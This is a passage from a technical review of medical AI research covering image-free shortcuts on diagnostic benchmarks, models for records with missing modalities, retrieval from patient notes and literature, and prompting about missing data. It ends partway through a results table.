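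The researchers attribute the excess to shortcuts, such as familiar wording or the position of the right option. But a question that needs its image can still contain useful text. If a patient's age and symptoms rule out two of the five diagnoses, a doctor who guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. GPT-5's 37.7% is what one would expect if the text left between two and three equally likely options. It is sound medicine to consider which diseases are common in such patients, but not to present the resulting guess as a firm diagnosis.

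The models may also have seen these published questions and their answers during training. Shuffling the options tests whether they had learned the position of the right one. Without the image, shuffling lowered GPT-5's score from 37.7% to 32.0% and o3's to 31.4%, but didn't change o4-mini's. This is weak evidence that the models had learned positions, because GPT-5 got just ten fewer questions right, and with the image it got eight more right after the same shuffle.

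The researchers then kept the right option and replaced between one and four of the wrong ones. GPT-5's accuracy changed as follows:

| Wrong options replaced | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.7% | 33.1% | 29.2% | 24.3% | 20.0% |
| With image | 66.3% | 69.7% | 73.7% | 86.3% | 90.9% |

A model that had memorised the diagnosis should still pick it when the wrong options are replaced. GPT-5's score fell to the level of guessing, so memorisation probably explains little of its original score, unless it needed the full original set of options to recall the answers. More likely, it had been rejecting the original wrong options because their medical content or wording fit the text poorly. The new options also made the questions much easier for a model given the image, so the edit changed more than how familiar the options were.

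In another version, "unknown" replaced one wrong option. It was arguably the honest answer without the image, but it was scored as wrong. GPT-5's text-only accuracy rose to 42.9%. If the four wrong options had been equally likely to be chosen, removing one would have raised accuracy to about 45%, so GPT-5 seems to have rarely chosen "unknown".

GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions because it usually refused to choose. It lost only one point on the JAMA questions, where the text was usually enough, so it didn't refuse everything. Of the models in the table, this older one coped best with missing images. However, one component of the researchers' robustness score counts every loss of accuracy after image removal as fragility. GPT-4o gets about 0.88 on that component and GPT-5 gets 0.93, while a model that ignored every image would get a perfect 1.

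We can't be sure from a model's explanation whether it used an image. Reviewers found that the models had justified some correct answers by citing features that weren't in the image.

### Newer models

Later models have replaced all five in the table, but models still score highly without images in recent tests. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on six sets of medical image questions. Average accuracy was 62.6% with images and text, 54.0% with only the text, and 29.7% with only the answer options.

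They also built a set of 1,000 questions with fewer such clues, on which text-only accuracy was 5.2%. That is far below chance for an ordinary multiple-choice question, so the set probably over-represents questions that models had got wrong without the image. It is a useful test of reading images, but it can't show how many medical questions need an image.

A text-only model is another baseline, since it can't use images. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), the text-only MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% on questions about chest X-rays. Gemma-4-26B scored 68.8% and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 65.0%, so having the image probably helped them. But the text-only model beat the much larger Mistral-Small-4-119B, which had access to the X-rays, by 10 points on the questions they shared.

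Some of the text-only model's success came from its tendency to say yes. When asked whether a finding was present, it said yes 92.6% of the time and was right on 57.5% of those questions. The accuracy of a model that always says yes depends on how often the finding is present in the test. The investigators therefore scored the questions that need the image by balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on X-rays with the finding and its accuracy on X-rays without it, so always saying yes scores only 50%.

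*IMCBench* (2026) tested models in conversations with simulated patients about medical images. Removing the image lowered scores for handling uncertainty by an average of 0.08 on a five-point scale. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.19, while Llama 4 Maverick and Nova 2 Lite barely changed. Removing the patient's history and medication list lowered safety scores by 0.23, a larger loss than removing the image caused. The simulated patient gave that history only when asked, so some of the loss may come from questions the models didn't ask.

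### When the image and the text disagree

When an image contradicts the text, a careful model would point out the conflict, because either source could be wrong or belong to another patient. Most benchmarks instead score the model's answer against a single diagnosis.

In the 2025 stress tests, the researchers replaced some NEJM images with ones that supported a wrong option, without changing the text or answer options. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. The researchers interpret the drops as a failure to revise the answer, which makes sense only if the option supported by the new image was scored as correct. If so, GPT-5 followed the new image about half the time, which it could not have done if it ignored images.

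In other cases, GPT-5 may have kept the original diagnosis after the image was swapped because it had learned to associate the question with its published answer. It may instead have relied on the text, which still described the original patient, and trusting a detailed history over a single image can be reasonable. The new images may also have been less typical of their diseases. Testing doctors on the swapped questions would show how much harder the questions had become.

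The chest X-ray study has a cleaner version of this test. It replaces an X-ray that shows a finding with one that doesn't, or the reverse, so the right answer to a yes-or-no question about that finding flips. The share of a model's answers that flip directly measures whether it uses the image.

*MedReaMM* (2026) tested how well models diagnose patients from a medical record, images and captions describing the images. The models did best with all three, but when the captions came from other patients' cases, they did considerably worse than with no captions at all. The paper concludes that models rely on captions to interpret images. A wrong caption could also mislead a person, but a careful reader would notice if it described a different part of the body.

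### Images and expert descriptions of them

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MEDSYN*, tested whether models respond to the same evidence differently when it comes as an image or as text. They collected 452 difficult published cases with an average of 8.4 images each, including scans, microscope slides and laboratory results. A case qualified only if the images were readable and the evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis. The models chose the final diagnosis from several options, first with the original images and then with the findings that the experts in the published case had drawn from them. These are the results for the 398 English cases:

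| Model | Original images | Expert findings as text |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 64.1% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.5% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.9% | 65.6% |
| InternVL3-78B | 44.7% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.9% | 50.5% |

All nine models tested with an expert's description of the images gained between 11 and 19 points. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model with the original images, scored 64.6%, compared with an average of 72.1% for two senior physicians. Chen and colleagues conclude that reading images is the main obstacle. The gains probably overstate how large an obstacle it is, because an expert's description also picks out the findings that matter.

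Removing the history and physical examination sometimes improved accuracy. It rose by 7.0 points for Lingshu and 3.5 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, two small medical models, and by 0.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model from which both were built. Replacing the history with random text of the same length also raised scores, by 0.8 to 4.8 points, so a shorter prompt can't fully explain the gains. Chen and colleagues believe that the history distracted the models from more decisive images. But the researchers had also chosen wrong options that closely resembled the right diagnosis, and a history that fits every option can't help anyone choose between them. Doctors need the history earlier, to decide which diseases to consider and which scans to order.

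To measure how much a model uses each piece of evidence, Chen and colleagues compare the probabilities it gives the possible diagnoses with and without that evidence. They call the difference Evidence Sensitivity:

*S* = JSD(*p* with the evidence, *p* without it)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of probabilities is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies, and it is zero when the sets are identical. Suppose a model assigns 50% to each of two diagnoses. A written description of a microscope slide moves the probabilities to 90% and 10%, which gives a sensitivity of 0.147 bits. The slide itself moves them only to 60% and 40%, which gives 0.007 bits. The model makes far more use of the description than of the image, although both concern the same tissue.

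They then summarise the mismatch over all cases:

Gap = Σ(*S*<sub>image</sub> − *S*<sub>text</sub>)² / Σ*S*<sub>text</sub>²

The gap is 0 if a model responds equally to an image and its description, and 1 if it never responds to the image. The three small models averaged 0.93, 0.95 and 0.98, close to the value for a model that ignores images. However, in some cases they did respond to an image, and hardly at all to its description.

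The model with the smallest gap was also the most accurate, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Telling the models to pay attention to microscope slides raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points, or one to six cases. Sensitivity measures only whether an answer changed, so a model that misreads a slide and becomes confident in the wrong disease can still score highly.

### Who lacks which modality

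Published cases come with all their images, but hospital records often lack whole modalities. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2025) covers 20,000 intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV. All had structured data, such as laboratory results and vital signs. Radiology reports existed for 85.0%, discharge summaries for 75.5% and chest X-ray images for only 26.1%.

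Patients with more kinds of data were more likely to return to hospital or intensive care, probably because doctors order more scans and write more about sicker patients. The data are therefore missing not at random, and deleting X-rays from randomly chosen patients would not reproduce this pattern.

### Building a model that expects gaps

A general language model needs no special design to accept an incomplete record, because the software can leave the missing part out of the prompt. A purpose-built prediction model usually takes inputs of a fixed shape, so its developers must decide how to fill any gaps. Liang and colleagues use the pattern of gaps itself as evidence.

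Their system first converts each available modality into a list of numbers, *e*. It also records which modalities the patient has, for example (1, 0, 1, 1) for a patient who lacks only the X-ray. A small network turns this pattern into a second list, *z*, which sets the weight of each modality:

Weighted *e* = *δ* × σ(*Wz* + *b*) × *e*

Here *δ* is 1 if the modality is present and 0 if it's missing, *W* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ keeps each weight between 0 and 1. A missing X-ray therefore contributes nothing, and the system can give more weight to the radiology report instead. An attention mechanism then combines the weighted lists into one description of the patient.

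During training, the system also hides one modality at a time and predicts that modality's list of numbers from the others. It learns, for example, what an X-ray is likely to show given the report.

The last step corrects predictions separately for each combination of missing records. Suppose the system predicts that 12% of patients with neither an X-ray nor a discharge summary will return within 30 days, but only 9% do. It then subtracts three percentage points from the prediction for each patient missing both records. The system calculates the error on one half of the group and applies the correction to the other half, so that the correction isn't fitted to the patients it is applied to.

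The table shows how AUC on MIMIC-IV improved with each addition. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Version | Readmission in 30 days | Later intensive care | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple combination | 0.717 | 0.801 | 0.814 |
| With weighting by pattern | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.894 |
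| With reconstruction | 0.811 | 0.889 | 0.929 |
| With correction by pattern | 0.866 | 0.982 | 0.947 |

The full system outperformed all 13 comparison methods, but some of the improvements are suspiciously large. The correction applies the same shift to all patients in the same half of the dataset who have the same pattern of missing data, so it can't improve their ranking relative to each other. If the correction alone raised the AUC for predicting a return to intensive care from 0.889 to 0.982, the pattern of missing data must nearly identify which patients returned.

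The choice of data may explain part of this. Liang and colleagues say they excluded patients with multiple admissions, which is hard to reconcile with predicting readmission. Doctors write discharge summaries at the end of a stay, so neither the text nor its absence should help predict a death during that stay.

A pattern of missing data learned in one hospital can also mislead a model in another. If one hospital X-rays only its sickest patients and another X-rays everyone, a missing image means different things in the two places. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do worse when data are missing randomly or for non-clinical reasons.

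### Losing notes or losing measurements

Al Jorf and Shamout (2026), in *AgentRx*, added modalities one at a time to the prompts of small vision-language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to predict deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They started with a summary of each patient's age, sex and medical history from before admission, which avoids giving away the outcome. The figures are AUCs:

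| Data in the prompt | Qwen2.5-VL | HuatuoGPT-Vision | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient summary | 0.667 | 0.692 | 0.642 |
| Plus chest X-ray | 0.671 | 0.695 | 0.658 |
| Plus radiology reports | 0.732 | 0.742 | 0.734 |
| Plus measurements | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.741 |

Radiology reports helped these models far more than X-ray images or measurements did. But only 1,174 of the 4,925 test patients had an X-ray image, while 4,454 had reports, which also covered other scans. A large benefit for the patients with X-rays would therefore look small when averaged over all test patients.

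The models may also have made poor use of the measurements, which they received as long lists of times and values. MedPatch, a smaller system trained on this task with a dedicated component for each modality, reached an AUC of 0.877. Giving each modality to a separate copy of Qwen and having the copies debate lowered Qwen's AUC to 0.631, below that of a single copy given only the patient summary.

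In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on vital signs from the first 24 hours in intensive care, marking which values were missing. With demographic details added, it predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC of 0.878. Adding chest X-rays raised the AUC to 0.880, while adding radiology reports instead raised it to 0.894. Adding both gave at most 0.892, no better than adding only the reports. The measurements had the most influence on the predictions, and images mattered much more among patients who had every modality.

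The two studies used different patients and time windows, so their AUCs aren't directly comparable. Neither study took one complete system and removed the reports and the measurements in turn, so neither directly shows which loss does more harm. Losing the reports is probably worse for a small language model that reads numbers as text, while losing the measurements is probably worse for a system with a component trained on vital signs, since adding reports to the measurements raised the AUC by only 0.016.

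## Retrieving the right evidence from records and medical literature

Even a model that can read text, tables and images depends on software to choose which parts of a long record go into its prompt. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. In tests from 2025 and 2026, searching a patient's notes worked about as well as supplying as many notes as would fit in the prompt, but both methods left out important facts. Searching medical literature helped weaker models but made some of the strongest ones less accurate.

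Medical literature and patient records supply different evidence. A search of the literature can find that spironolactone is risky when potassium is high, but the patient's own potassium result has to come from their record, and it will be there only if somebody measured and entered it. A system that searches only the literature may therefore give a well-referenced answer without the potassium result that the decision depends on.

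### From record to prompt

*Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system that splits each note into passages of 512 tokens and builds two indexes. The keyword index scores passages by the query words they contain, giving more weight to rare words; the standard formula is BM25. The other index stores an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Dense retrieval looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

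The system then merges the two rankings:

Score = 1/(*c* + keyword rank) + 1/(*c* + embedding rank)

If the constant *c* is 60, a passage ranked fifth in both lists scores 0.031, while one ranked first in one list and 40th in the other scores 0.026. Passages that rank fairly high in both searches can therefore beat those that rank very high in only one. Another model, the reranker, then compares the query with the remaining passages in more detail. The software puts the best ones in date order, and the language model answers from them.

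Suppose a doctor asks for the latest potassium result, and the newest note gives it as "K 5.6". These invented examples show what can go wrong at each step:

| Step | Abbreviations | Copied notes | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | "K 5.6" loses its heading, "Electrolytes" | Every copy becomes another passage | The date stays at the top of the note, in a different passage |
| Indexing | The keyword index treats "K" and "potassium" as unrelated | Monday's result also appears under Friday's date | A result from 2019 gets the date of the note that mentions it |
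| Search | A keyword search for "potassium" misses "K 5.6" | Ten copies of one result fill ten places | "Latest" matches that word instead of the newest result |
| Reranking | "K" looks like vitamin K | Identical copies rise together | An old passage with closer wording beats the newest one |
| Prompting | The prompt lacks the passage that explains the shorthand | Repeats use up the space | Sorting by score loses the order of events |
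| Answering | The model picks the wrong meaning | The model takes repetition for confirmation | The model reports an old result as current |

Embedding models don't always match an abbreviation to its full term. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared "renal cell carcinoma" with its abbreviation, "RCC", using three embedding models. The similarity was 0.06 with one general model, 0.25 with another and 0.74 with a medical one.

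In *CliniQ*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested searches for diseases, procedures and drugs in 1,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. They found that BM25 was competitive with dense retrieval and general embedding models beat medical ones. The hardest matches required an inference, such as linking a search for "hypertension" to "amlodipine", a blood-pressure drug.

Training on hospital notes improved a small embedding model's searches of patient notes. Zhao, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *DR.EHR*, taught the model to associate passages from MIMIC-IV with full names, synonyms and related treatments. On CliniQ's searches within one patient's note, its mean average precision rose from 74.5 to 89.1. A general model about 60 times larger scored 80.2. A score of 100 would mean that every relevant passage ranked above every irrelevant one. The training and test notes came from the same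 Boston hospital, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

Copied text is common even within one hospital stay. *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries, found that 19.9% of sentences repeated earlier content from the same admission. Removing duplicates before the search, as TRACE does, would free space for other evidence. But *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) notes that repeats can also reinforce a correct answer or clarify a badly worded passage.

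### Precision and recall

Two measures describe the quality of a search:

Precision = relevant passages retrieved / all passages retrieved

Recall = relevant passages retrieved / all relevant passages in the collection

If a record has five relevant passages, a search that returns 20 passages, including four of those five, has 20% precision and 80% recall. Returning more passages tends to raise recall and lower precision.

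High recall for individual facts can still leave many answers incomplete. Suppose a decision needs five facts and the search finds each one independently with probability 0.9. It finds all five only 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). To find all five 90% of the time, it would have to find each fact about 98% of the time. In real records, the facts aren't found independently, because a search that finds a discharge summary may find several at once. If all five facts were always in the same passage, the search would find all of them 90% of the time.

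### Searching the medical literature

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) examined where literature searches fail. For 100 patient questions and 100 exam-style cases, they listed the facts that an adequate answer must contain, 1,924 in all. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,482 judgements about the passages a standard system retrieved, the passages the models cited and the answers the models wrote.

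| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages that were relevant | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Essential facts covered by retrieved passages | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Essential facts covered by cited passages | 30.6% | 22.1% |
| Factual responses, without and then with retrieval | 68.0%, 62.0% | 39.5%, 38.5% |

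Both models received the same 16 passages per question, and for 31% of questions, none of the passages was relevant. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of that material in its answer.

Poor retrieval also made the models omit essential facts they would otherwise have included. When the search found no evidence for an essential fact, Llama included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered the same questions without retrieval. When the search found the evidence and Llama cited it, inclusion rose from 51.9% without retrieval to 57.1%. This rise is weaker evidence that retrieval helped, because a model that cites a passage on some point is probably already discussing that point.

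Kim and colleagues then tried two fixes together. The model first wrote out its reasoning, which the software used to search. A filter trained on the experts' judgements then removed passages that seemed irrelevant. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the same model without retrieval. The benchmarks are five sets of medical questions, and the clinical cases come from *JAMA*.

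| Model | Benchmarks, standard | Benchmarks, improved | Cases, standard | Cases, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

GPT-5.4, the newest of these models, did best without retrieval. Its training had probably covered most of what the retrieved passages could add, while irrelevant passages could still mislead it. Public test questions also seldom depend on a recent guideline or a hospital's own protocol, where retrieval would help a strong model more.

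In a sample of the *JAMA* cases, experts still judged 36.3% of the passages cited by the improved system irrelevant. Searching with the model's own reasoning can also reinforce a mistake. In one child's case, the model first suspected parvovirus, so the system searched for evidence on that and found nothing on ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis.

The improved system also helped Llama-3.1-8B with real patients' notes. On 2,019 dermatology consultations, the model's top diagnosis matched a documented one 10.5 percentage points more often than without retrieval. But dermatologists who reviewed 40 of the cases found that the model had missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six, the same number as with standard retrieval or no retrieval.

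Retrieval helped more when a single document contained the answer. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* used questions based on published systematic reviews. Adding the top three abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, raised GPT-5's accuracy from 67.8% to 75.2%. Supplying the abstract of the right review instead raised it above 90%, which suggests that a better search could add much of the difference. Adding a random abstract did little harm.

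### When the sources conflict

A search can also return relevant studies that contradict each other. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) asked six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines, including questions about how to use it and its side effects. Five models answered from PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. The reference answers came from patient leaflets published by Australia's medicines regulator.

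For each question, the models received five abstracts chosen in one of three ways: those most similar to the question, those that contradicted the other candidates most, or those that contradicted them least. To measure contradiction, a classifier compared similar sentences from each pair of abstracts. Answers were scored by their word overlap with the leaflet (ROUGE-1).

| Model | Most similar | Least contradictory | Most contradictory |
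|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.131 |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| Average | 0.131 | 0.118 | 0.114 |

Javadi and colleagues report that contradictory abstracts lowered the average score by 18.2%, but the scores in their table give a fall of about 13%. Contradiction may not have caused most of that fall, since scores dropped by 9% even with the least contradictory abstracts, probably because these were less relevant to the question. The difference between the least and most contradictory sets is the better test of contradiction, and it was under 4%.

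Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether advice is right, as it was for the transcriptions of patients' speech. The study found that contradiction slightly changed the wording of answers by older, mostly small models, but it doesn't show how often a model gave a patient outdated advice.

### The argument that missed evidence will matter most

Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, argue that missed evidence will hold clinical tools back more than invented statements. Their argument concerns searches of the patient's own record and has five premises:

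1. Clinical tools need the patient's history, but a whole record is often too long, slow or costly to put in a prompt. Software therefore has to search it.
2. If the search misses an important fact, the doctor may make a decision without it.
3. A doctor can check an invented statement by following a link to its source. An omission has no link to follow, and reading the whole record to find it would defeat the purpose of the tool.
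4. Developers can't easily measure how much a search misses. People usually label only the top results from several search systems, so nobody counts a relevant passage that every system missed.
5. Language models are improving faster than search methods, so invented statements should become rarer sooner than missed evidence.

The third premise is consistent with the tests of AI-written notes, in which judges found added facts far more easily than omissions. Links help less if doctors rarely follow them, as Roberts and colleagues acknowledge. The fourth premise is less of an obstacle within one patient's record, because a model can list the facts in every note and clinicians can check them, although the model may also miss some.

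The fifth is a forecast, which the paper supports by noting that a search system from the 1960s won the first round of a 2020 competition on COVID-19 literature. But newer methods were clearly ahead by the third round, once there were data to tune them. DR.EHR is another sign that training on the right material improves search. The paper also says that, to its authors' knowledge, there is no large study of the harm that missed evidence causes.

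### Putting the whole record in the prompt

Longer context windows could reduce the need for retrieval, since no search can miss evidence if the whole record fits in the prompt. Roberts and colleagues accept that longer windows will help but expect records to grow as well.

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of this reply on real notes. Its benchmark, BRIE, has 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting one of 68 Stanford patients. A typical patient had about 400 earlier notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and answers from facts in the notes, and physicians checked them. The main measure, fact recall, is the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer.

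When the context window was filled with the patient's most recent notes, Claude Opus 4.7 had a fact recall of 0.78, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.73 and GPT-5.4 0.72. Dense retrieval matched or beat this method for each model and used 69% fewer tokens on average. The largest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, whose fact recall rose from 0.43 to about 0.61. Letting Claude Opus 4.7 run its own keyword searches lowered its fact recall by 0.08.

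The next table shows how much fact recall fell on two kinds of difficult question, averaged across models:

| Method | Evidence from several encounters | Evidence more than 180,000 tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| Recent notes, full window | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Recent notes, up to 180,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Dense retrieval | 0.13 | No significant fall |
| Keyword retrieval (BM25) | 0.14 | No significant fall |
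| Searches run by the model | 0.20 | No significant fall |

Some records contained millions of tokens, so older notes didn't fit in even the largest context windows. But the models also missed facts that were in the prompt. One patient had a kidney infection, and the doctor asked about the most recent urinary infection. Given the recent notes, Claude Opus 4.7 mixed up separate admissions and left out the culture report, which named the bacterium and the drugs that would work against it. With dense retrieval, it found the report.

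Models omitted facts much more often than they invented them. In a sample of 50 questions, the notes supported 99.2% of the facts they gave that were not in the reference answer. Some apparent omissions were only differences of interpretation. Scoring each response against the most favourable of several valid answers raised fact recall by 0.12, though choosing the best of several scores will always raise the result. Fact recall also gives a trivial detail the same weight as a dangerous allergy.

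The other head-to-head studies used shorter records, so they come closer to comparing the whole record with retrieval. AlMannaa and colleagues tested six versions of their retrieval system on MIMIC notes of 8,000 to 131,000 tokens. On questions that draw on several discharge summaries, Qwen2.5-32B scored 62.5 for correctness with all the notes and between 60.4 and 73.5 with retrieval. On questions about a single note, it scored 50.3 with all the notes and between 51.2 and 60.5 with retrieval.

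Retrieval may work less well than giving the model all the notes when a question is about change over time, because it can leave out steps in the sequence. On 41 such questions, using all the notes produced the better answer 54% of the time and retrieval 37%. The difference is only seven questions, so it could be due to chance.

Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, compared the methods on 100 artificial patient histories averaging 35,000 tokens. Their overall averages strongly favour retrieval, but one of the four models, Mistral, gave a valid answer to only 179 of 1,000 questions when it received full histories. Two models, GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, had context windows large enough for every history. The table compares their accuracy with the full history and with up to 7,000 tokens of retrieved passages and facts:

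| Questions | GLM-4, full | GLM-4, retrieved | Llama, full | Llama, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 63.3% | 65.4% | 52.1% | 54.1% |
| Unanswerable | 12.2% | 30.8% | 12.9% | 25.9% |

For these models, retrieval made little difference to performance on answerable questions but roughly doubled the rate of correct abstention. Some of those abstentions may have been correct by chance. GLM-4 abstained correctly even more often, 33.6% of the time, when it received only the most recent part of the history, perhaps because that part left out similar events that could be mistaken for the answer.

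These studies give more support to Roberts and colleagues' view that omissions are important than to their explanation of the cause. A better search would help when the evidence is old or the record is too long for the prompt, but not when the model misses a fact already in the prompt.

### Related text and complete evidence

A search can return only relevant passages and still leave out the one that matters most. Suppose a doctor asks whether spironolactone is safe for a patient whose record contains the line "eGFR 28". eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, and 28 is low. Spironolactone raises potassium, and weak kidneys remove less of it, so the drug is more dangerous for this patient. A keyword search for "spironolactone" would miss the kidney result because that line doesn't mention the drug, but it would find notes that say only that the patient collected a prescription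 for it. An embedding model may have learned the connection between the drug and kidney function, but the result may still rank too low to be included in the prompt.

*MedBeads* (Nakajima, 2026) proposes storing such connections explicitly. Each item in the record, such as a test result or prescription, becomes a "bead" that nobody can alter. Written rules create links between beads, for example from a drug to the kidney results that affect its safety. To prepare a prompt, the software starts from one item and follows its links. It leaves out withdrawn entries, replaces corrected ones with the current version, and lists anything omitted for lack of space. If medical guidance changes, the software can rebuild the links without changing the record.

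This would include the kidney result in the evidence whatever its wording, as long as someone has written a rule for that drug. Without a rule, the result can still be missing, and the software won't list it as an omission. By default, the system follows only one clinical link from each starting item, so it may also miss facts connected through another result.

Nakajima converted the artificial records of 1,135 patients into about 960,000 beads and showed that the software could create the links and rebuild them consistently. The experiment didn't compare a model's answers with and without the links, so it is unknown whether the links reduce omissions.

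## Marking gaps, giving instructions and few-shot prompting

After software has chosen the evidence for a prompt, developers still have to decide how to mark missing data, what to tell the model about it, and whether to add solved examples. None of these choices requires retraining. In tests from 2025 and 2026, labelling missing results barely improved predictions of death, but telling a model how to interpret them helped. Solved examples helped most models extract facts from notes but made some models' risk estimates worse.

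### When a gap is evidence

Missingness is informative when the pattern of gaps changes the probability of an outcome, even after allowing for everything the record does contain. Let *O* be the recorded values, *M* the pattern of missing ones and *Y* the outcome, such as death:

P(*Y* | *O*, *M*) ≠ P(*Y* | *O*)

Suppose 100 intensive care patients have identical recorded results apart from lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. Doctors measured lactate in 40 of them, and 10 of those died. Of the 60 they didn't test, 3 died. The overall risk of death is 13%, but it is 25% for patients who had the test and 5% for those who didn't. This calculation doesn't use the lactate values. Having the test is a sign of risk because doctors ordered it for the patients who worried them.

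*Mind the data gap* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025; substantially revised 2026) connects this definition to the statistical classes of missing data. If values are missing at random and the gaps don't affect the outcome, the pattern of gaps adds nothing to the recorded values. Informative missingness therefore requires data that are missing not at random. The paper says the reverse also holds, but it proves only the first direction, and the reverse can fail. For example, people with high incomes might leave a question about income blank. Those values would be missing not at random, but the blanks would reveal nothing about an outcome unrelated to income.

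### Labels and instructions

The revised paper's main experiment used 500 MIMIC-IV patients in a coronary care unit, which treats serious heart disease. Qwen3 models of four sizes estimated each patient's risk of dying in the unit from data collected in the first 48 hours. The researchers compared four ways of handling tests that had no result:

- **Dropped:** the prompt leaves the test out.
- **Labelled:** the prompt lists the test as "Not measured".
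- **Open instruction:** the model must analyse why values are missing and whether their absence is informative.
- **Explicit instruction:** the model must treat missing values as a sign that the doctor considered the patient stable, and so as a reason to lower the risk.

They ran each version with no examples and with 20 or 50 other patients whose outcomes the model could see.

Marking a gap "not measured" can be false, since a result missing from the prompt may still exist elsewhere. "No result in this record" is safer. *Mind the Missing* (2025) inserted a word at each gap in a series of vital signs and found that the choice of word also affected how well a trained model performed. "Missing" worked better than "Null", and unrelated words such as "Apple" did worse than either.

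### Why a confident error is costly

A model that gives a probability needs a different score from one that answers yes or no. Log loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups patients by predicted risk, measures the gap between the average prediction and the actual death rate in each group, and averages those gaps across all patients.

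Suppose one of ten patients dies, and three models each give all ten the same risk:

| Predicted risk | Loss per survivor | Loss for the death | Average log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The model that predicts 1% does better than the first on nine patients out of ten, but its confident error on the tenth outweighs those gains. Both models are 90% accurate if anything above 50% counts as predicting death, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. The first model has a perfect ECE of zero, even though it can't tell which patient is in danger. AUC measures that ability, and *CURA* (2026) notes that most studies of clinical risk prediction focus on measures of this kind and give little attention to calibration.

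### Two sources of error

Kobayashi and colleagues divide a model's error into two parts. No prompt can remove the first, prior misalignment, because the model never learned how the measurements and gaps relate to the outcome. The second, estimation error, occurs when a prompt doesn't elicit the best prediction the model could make.

Let *p* be the true probability of what happened, *q*\* the probability the model would give with the best possible prompt, and *q* the one it gives with the actual prompt. Averaged over the true outcomes, the extra log loss compared with a perfect forecast is:

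E[ln(*p*/*q*)] = E[ln(*p*/*q*\*)] + E[ln(*q*\*/*q*)]

The first term on the right is prior misalignment and the second is estimation error. Suppose 10% of a group of patients die, the best prompt would lead the model to predict 20%, and the actual prompt leads it to predict 50%. The extra loss is 0.37, of which 0.04 is prior misalignment and 0.33 is estimation error. A better prompt could remove up to 0.33 of this loss, but removing the other 0.04 would require training the model.

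The revised paper writes the second term slightly differently, averaging over the model's own best forecast instead of the true outcomes. In this example, that gives 0.19, and the two parts no longer add up to the total. The 2025 version writes the term correctly. In practice, nobody can measure either part, because *p* and *q*\* are unknown. But prior misalignment is the same for every prompt, so when one prompt has a lower log loss than another, the difference comes from lower estimation error.

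### What the prompts changed

Each cell gives the ECE with no examples, 20 examples and 50 examples. Lower is better.

| Prompt | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
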